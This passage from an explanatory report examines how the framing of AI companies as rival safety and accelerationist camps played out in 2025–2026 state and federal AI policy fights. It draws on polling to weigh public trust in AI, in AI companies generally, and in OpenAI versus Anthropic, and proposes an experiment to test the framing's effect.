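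His account of SB 53 is good evidence against Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was too keen on state laws. It is a weaker answer to Calvin, because a company can support a state law one year and ask Congress to override state laws the next. The draft is also better evidence of regulatory capture than anything Sacks cited, since it would have protected every frontier lab from stricter state laws and set a high bar for federal intervention. Leading the Future also wants a single national standard to replace state laws, although Anthropic's version included evaluators and a power to block models.

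A more charitable reading is that fifty sets of state rules could conflict, and that a modest law with an inspection system might be the most Congress would pass. Anthropic could have made that case openly, but it circulated the text in private, so its usual allies first learned of the compromise from a reporter.

### Alliances across the labels

The fight over state AI laws has produced unusual alliances. In 2025 Republicans in Congress twice tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state regulation from Trump's budget bill. When the idea returned in November, Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren again opposed it (Institute for Family Studies, *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, backlash erupts*, 2025). Both already distrusted large companies, which gave them a reason to object whether or not they believed in superintelligence.

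Bannon has since moved closer to the safety side's proposals. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their request is stricter than anything in Anthropic's draft. The prevailing view inside the White House was the opposite, and even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval.

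Warren joined three Republicans, Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, on a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China's military (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). Anthropic also favours controls on chip exports, and Public First's network supported Ricketts. Banks described the bill as a way to win an arms race with China, so a policy that Anthropic backs as a precaution also appeals to people who want America to develop AI faster.

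Two camps are too few to describe even the groups around Trump. In Perrotta's *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (2026), a White House reporter tells Bannon that four coalitions are competing for the president's attention, three of them united against the accelerationists. The coalitions form two sides on whether to speed up AI, but the three opposed to the accelerationists have separate reasons and would probably write different laws.

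### What the story changed

Cryptocurrency is a useful comparison because it has no movement of people who think it will end the world. Before the 2024 elections, the crypto industry built the Fairshake super PAC network and spent tens of millions of dollars supporting its allies and opposing its critics. According to White's newsletter, Citation Needed, Leading the Future copied that model and shares a strategist with Fairshake. White puts the two industries' combined spending in the 2026 midterms at $250 million. Subtracting the $79 million from AI groups leaves about $170 million for crypto. An industry facing new rules will evidently spend this much without a story about doomers. Google, Meta and OpenAI evidently did not need one to oppose SB 1047 either.

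Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for Public First. Companies rarely pay for a campaign to regulate their own product more strictly than their competitors want. Anthropic does have something to gain, since its business customers may like a supplier with a reputation for being careful, and the rules would also bind OpenAI. But its political spending added to its conflict with an administration that was already fighting it over the Pentagon's terms, and a company thinking only of revenue could have kept quiet, as many did. Anthropic's beliefs about safety probably mattered, and so did its wish to be seen as the company that holds them.

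The two-camp story has also changed how people argue. Sacks could dismiss a warning as a business strategy without saying whether it was true, much as e/acc supporters had been doing online, and critics of Leading the Future could dismiss the case for one national law because of who paid for the advertisements. This habit is understandable when the donors stand to gain so much, but it is a poor way to judge a bill. Knowing what Open Philanthropy had funded does not show whether SB 1047's threshold was well chosen, and the same applies to the figure of 50 casualties in Anthropic's draft.

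Anthropic's reputation for safety worked against it in October. If Meta had circulated the same draft bill, safety advocates would have opposed it, but few would have felt betrayed, and Gold's (2026) story about a "safety-promoting" lab on the defensive, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, would have been less newsworthy. Within four days, the anger led Anthropic to promise revisions. This is one of the few cases where the two-camp story seems to have changed what a company did about a law, because people held Anthropic to its safety label.

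## Effects on public trust

Polls show that most Americans distrust AI companies as a group, but there is little sign that the two-camp story has changed how much they trust OpenAI or Anthropic. Most have no opinion of Anthropic, whereas the safety advocates who turned against it over its draft bill knew the company well.

Pollsters ask about trust in AI itself, in the companies that make it, and in one company compared with another. News reports often treat the answers as interchangeable. The two-camp story describes a difference between companies, so polls that compare companies test it most directly.

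### Trust in AI itself

In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults, "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" Thirty-six percent said they did not trust it at all, up from 27% in August 2025, and another 27% said they trusted it "a little". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) combines these groups to conclude that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI. If people who trust AI a little were counted as trusting it, the same poll would show that most Americans trust AI.

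More specific questions produce different figures. Around the start of April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to do particular things. About 23% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to "make ethical decisions", and 32% to "make unbiased decisions".

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. This question measures mood more than trust, but it covers a longer period. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Pew carried out the 2023 survey in the summer, a few months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. The big rise therefore came before most people could have heard of a split between two camps, and the share has barely changed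 after three years of coverage. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely cause of the rise.

### Trust in AI companies as a group

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. In August 2024 the figures were 8%, 24% and 59%. The question covers any company that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, so the answers don't only reflect confidence in AI developers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which has the same limitation, found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

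In its own survey, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. According to tokenfeed, the survey questioned 51,993 people in November and December 2025. The low figure partly reflects the question, because someone can think a company behaves well and still want elected officials to make the decisions.

Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that in July 2026, 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably. The same share, 65%, agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products". That wording invites a harsher answer, and the result measures how many people will accept an accusation when a pollster offers it, which is more useful for writing campaign advertisements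 than for measuring trust.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

In March 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon dispute reached the headlines, 74% of registered voters had heard of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic, according to *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026). The survey showed 2,187 voters a list of companies that included an invented one, Moros, to catch careless answers. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of it. Products are better known than the companies that make them. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% of Claude.

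People can recognize an AI company's name without having a view of it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), which covered feelings towards six AI companies, most respondents didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

Which company people trust more depends on the question and on who answers it. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a company "to do the right thing". YouGov scores general impressions of a product among people who know it. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which Axios (2026) reported in May, ranks 100 highly visible companies by reputation, using ratings from people familiar with them. In a summer poll summarized by TechSpot, CNBC and Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports opinions of the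 two chief executives at the start of October.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company, all adults (Laughlin) | 32% trust, 23% distrust, 44% no opinion | 17% trust, 9% distrust, 73% no opinion |
| The same, counting only people with an opinion | 58% trust | 65% trust |
| Impression score for the chatbot (YouGov) | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| Reputation rank out of 100 (Axios) | 68th | 15th |
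| Trust in the chief executive, ages 18 to 34 (TechSpot) | 31% | 24% |
| View of the chief executive, all adults (Navigator Research) | 13% favourable, 22% unfavourable, 65% unfamiliar | 6% favourable, 12% unfavourable, 83% unfamiliar |

Anthropic leads OpenAI in trust among people who have an opinion, and it places far higher in the Harris ranking. OpenAI has the more popular chatbot, and young adults trust its chief executive more. Familiarity may explain part of these results. The minority who know Anthropic probably follow AI news more closely than most people and may have liked what they read. People who don't yet know the company might not share that opinion if they learned about it.

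The poll of young adults needs the most caution. Euronews (2026), which reported a sample of 1,088, found that each of the nine leaders was distrusted by a majority, and that about 75% distrusted Amodei. But trust and distrust add up to 100%, so people apparently could not answer "don't know". When Navigator let adults of all ages say they were unfamiliar with Amodei, 83% did, so many of the young people counted as distrusting him had probably never heard of him.

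### Reaction to the Pentagon dispute

If the two-camp story affects trust, the effect should have been easiest to see in the days after 27 February 2026, when the government punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use and OpenAI took the work. Claude reached first place in US app downloads on Saturday 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The market research firm Sensor Tower said Claude led only on iPhones that day but across all phones by Monday, according to an Associated Press article in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday.

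The timing makes it very likely that the dispute caused the surge. But people install apps out of curiosity as well as approval. Download charts also favour newcomers, because most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it. The 775% increase is hard to interpret without the usual daily number of reviews, and angry people can leave reviews without having been regular customers.

There is much less evidence about cancelled subscriptions. Bulldog Reporter (2026), a public relations trade site, mentioned reports that OpenAI had offered a free month to people who tried to cancel. Subscription businesses often do this, and the offer can't show how many people left.

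Polls taken at the time measured agreement with Anthropic's position. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), conducted in the second week of March, 47% of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Pete Hegseth. The description shown to voters said Anthropic's limits were there "to prevent misuse", which favours the company, and naming Hegseth encouraged people to answer by party. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

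A poll of 1,976 people on 25 February, before Trump's order, avoided some of these problems. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, reported that 53% thought private AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. Among Republicans, 43% supported letting companies set restrictions. Neither poll shows that anyone's trust changed, because respondents answered only once. A voter who sided with Anthropic in March may have held the same opinion about military AI for years.

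Morning Consult tracks trust over time. Its net score is the share of people who trust a company minus the share who distrust it. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Laughlin reports, Anthropic's score rose by 1.4 points and OpenAI's fell by 2.2. Both changes fit the two-camp story, but they are tiny. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each company. Even with 5,000 in both months, chance could easily move the score by 2 points for Anthropic or 3 for OpenAI. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the quarrel, gained the most, at 6 points.

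Anthropic first appeared in the Harris poll in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), so it has no earlier ranking for comparison. Its 15th place could reflect the dispute or an older reputation.

Despite the surge in downloads, Claude was still not a mass-market favourite by the summer. Among adults who had used generative AI in the previous month, 33.7% preferred ChatGPT and 6.1% preferred Claude, which came fifth, just behind Apple's Siri. Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), which reprints YouGov's announcement, again reports the largest gain for Gemini. People may prefer one chatbot and trust another company more, but a large and lasting boycott of ChatGPT would probably have shown up in these figures.

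### After the September 2026 resignations

Coxon's resignation on 7 September and Amodei's essay five days later put warnings about AI on front pages. In Navigator Research's September survey, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By the first days of October, after weeks of alarming news, the figures were 46% and 45%. Navigator found the recovery especially strong among Republicans, whose favourable share rose from 47% to 54%. Between the two surveys, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and told them they should regulate themselves, so his supporters may have been following him. The alarm may also have made favourability unusually low in September.

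People's views on the pace of AI barely changed. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing "too quickly". In October, 64% told the Associated Press and NORC that it was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The two polls worded the question slightly differently, but a large shift would still have been visible. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October. The Pentagon dispute and the break-in at Hugging Face also happened in that period, so the rise can't be attributed to the resignations alone.

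A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). This distrust applies to the whole industry and is closer to Coxon's criticism of both companies than to an account in which one of them is good.

### Trust that a company has not earned

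In psychology, the halo effect is the tendency for a good opinion of someone in one respect to improve people's opinion of them in others. Anthropic earned some trust in February by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Someone who installed Claude for that reason was rewarding a real decision, but would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic was keeping all its safety promises. As Goldman pointed out that week, the company had recently loosened its safety framework.

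The Harris ranking may be another example. It puts Anthropic 53 places above OpenAI, while the Future of Life Institute's experts had given both companies a C+ for safety five months earlier. But reputation also covers things like products and service, so the gap doesn't reflect opinions about safety alone, and one panel's grade doesn't settle what reputation a company deserves.

Companies have a reason to seek this kind of trust. In Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, safety guardrails ranked first, at 44%, among the things people said would make them trust AI more. But customers see only the announcements and can't inspect the guardrails themselves, so a company can announce more than it does. Few people have a view of Anthropic, which limits the risk for now, though the officials and corporate buyers who do know it make decisions that matter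 more than a consumer's choice to download an app.

### Warnings as marketing

The story can also make people discount what any company says about danger. In April 2026 Amodei warned that AI could cause a serious employment crisis, just after Anthropic unveiled a model so capable that the company gave access only to selected partners. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). By September Altman himself was warning about losing control of powerful systems.

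Altman's complaint resembles that of AI ethics researchers, who say such warnings advertise a product's power. During the Pentagon dispute, Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Anthropic had led the industry in pushing "ridiculous hype". She said this hype had helped persuade the military to rely on chatbots that make too many mistakes for use in weapons. Sacks reposted a comment that called Anthropic's troubles a "Hype Tax".

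Cummings's criticism is that the models' abilities are exaggerated, which doesn't make Anthropic's warning false. Amodei had refused partly because he thought the models were not reliable enough, and Cummings agrees. Admitting that a product is unreliable would also be unusual in an advertisement.

A listener can reasonably give less weight to a warning from someone who would issue it whether or not it was true. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its maker would warn the public 90% of the time if it were. How much the warning should change your mind depends on how often you think the company would raise a false alarm:

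| Chance of a warning if the model is safe | Chance that the model is dangerous, after a warning |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 5% | 67% |

Someone who believes that AI companies' warnings are all marketing learns nothing from them, and no further statement from a company can change their mind. Warnings that cost the company money are more persuasive because it has less reason to fake them. Delaying a model's public release for two months gives up sales, while a chief executive's essay costs almost nothing. Tests by outsiders help more, since they don't depend on the company's motives.

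There is little sign that the public as a whole dismisses the warnings. Ough was struck by how quickly critics cast doubt on Coxon's motives, but also reported that dozens of members of Congress were soon calling for action. In Morning Consult's May survey, 33% of people agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", and only 13% thought the companies sincerely wanted to limit the harm their products could do. Someone who agrees with the first statement and doubts the second distrusts the companies because they seem too relaxed about the danger. Only 20% saw a real risk that AI would end human civilization, but Morning Consult didn't ask the rest whether they had heard such warnings and dismissed them as advertising.

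### Research on strategy news and cynicism

Researchers have studied a similar problem in election coverage. In *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997), Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson distinguished strategy news, which explains what politicians do by their wish to win, from issue news, which explains problems and proposals. They edited newspaper and television reports into versions of each kind and gave them to volunteers over several days, in experiments on the 1991 Philadelphia mayoral race and the 1993 to 1994 fight over health care reform. People who received the strategy versions tended to be more cynical about politicians afterwards, though the differences were modest. The proposed explanation is that people who repeatedly see politicians' actions attributed to self-interest start to make that assumption themselves.

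Later studies support the basic result but limit it. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues found in 2001 that strategy coverage did the most damage among people without a party and those without a college degree. Claes de Vreese's 2004 experiment on the enlargement of the European Union found that people were more cynical immediately after a strategy report, but the effect had faded when he questioned them again. In an earlier study of Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, he and Holli Semetko found that strategy news was associated with greater cynicism but did not keep people from voting. Pippa Norris disputed the larger claim that the news makes people cynical, because surveys showed that those who followed it most were more trusting, but this could also be because trusting people choose to follow more news. In 2021 Alon Zoizner combined 32 studies and found that strategy coverage increased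 cynicism on average and that people learned less about the issues from it.

An article about Altman and Amodei refusing to join hands is strategy news in this sense, and an article about what their safety frameworks require is issue news. The results may not apply to AI companies, because voters usually already know the parties, while most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic. That could make the framing of AI companies more influential, or people could soon forget the article.

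Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran experiments on AI coverage with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more worried about catastrophe, at least for a short time, without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments varied which dangers people read about and didn't present the companies as two rival camps.

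### How to test the story directly

None of these polls and experiments measured how the two-camp story itself affects trust. An experiment could test this by giving people different articles about the same event, such as a company dropping a safety promise. One version would describe the company as the safety side of a feud, another would explain only what the promise was and what replaced it, and a control group would read about something unrelated. For some readers of each version, the article would instead say that the company had kept its promise. Everyone would then rate their trust in AI, in AI companies generally, and in OpenAI and Anthropic separately, and say whether they believed a warning from each company.

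If the label makes people trust a company more than it has earned, readers of the feud version should forgive a broken promise more readily than readers of the plain one. If it makes people cynical, they should be less likely to believe a warning from either company. The researchers would need about 1,560 readers in each group to detect a difference between 50% and 55% by the usual statistical standards. They would also need to question the readers again some weeks later, because the effect de Vreese found faded.

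A single article can't reproduce years of coverage, so it would also help to question the same people before and after real events. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that this can work. The center questioned 1,241 people in late winter and again in the summer of 2026. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed, but opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% across the full samples. Two more questions, about trust in OpenAI and Anthropic, would have shown whether the Pentagon dispute had any lasting effect, if the first round finished before the dispute began.
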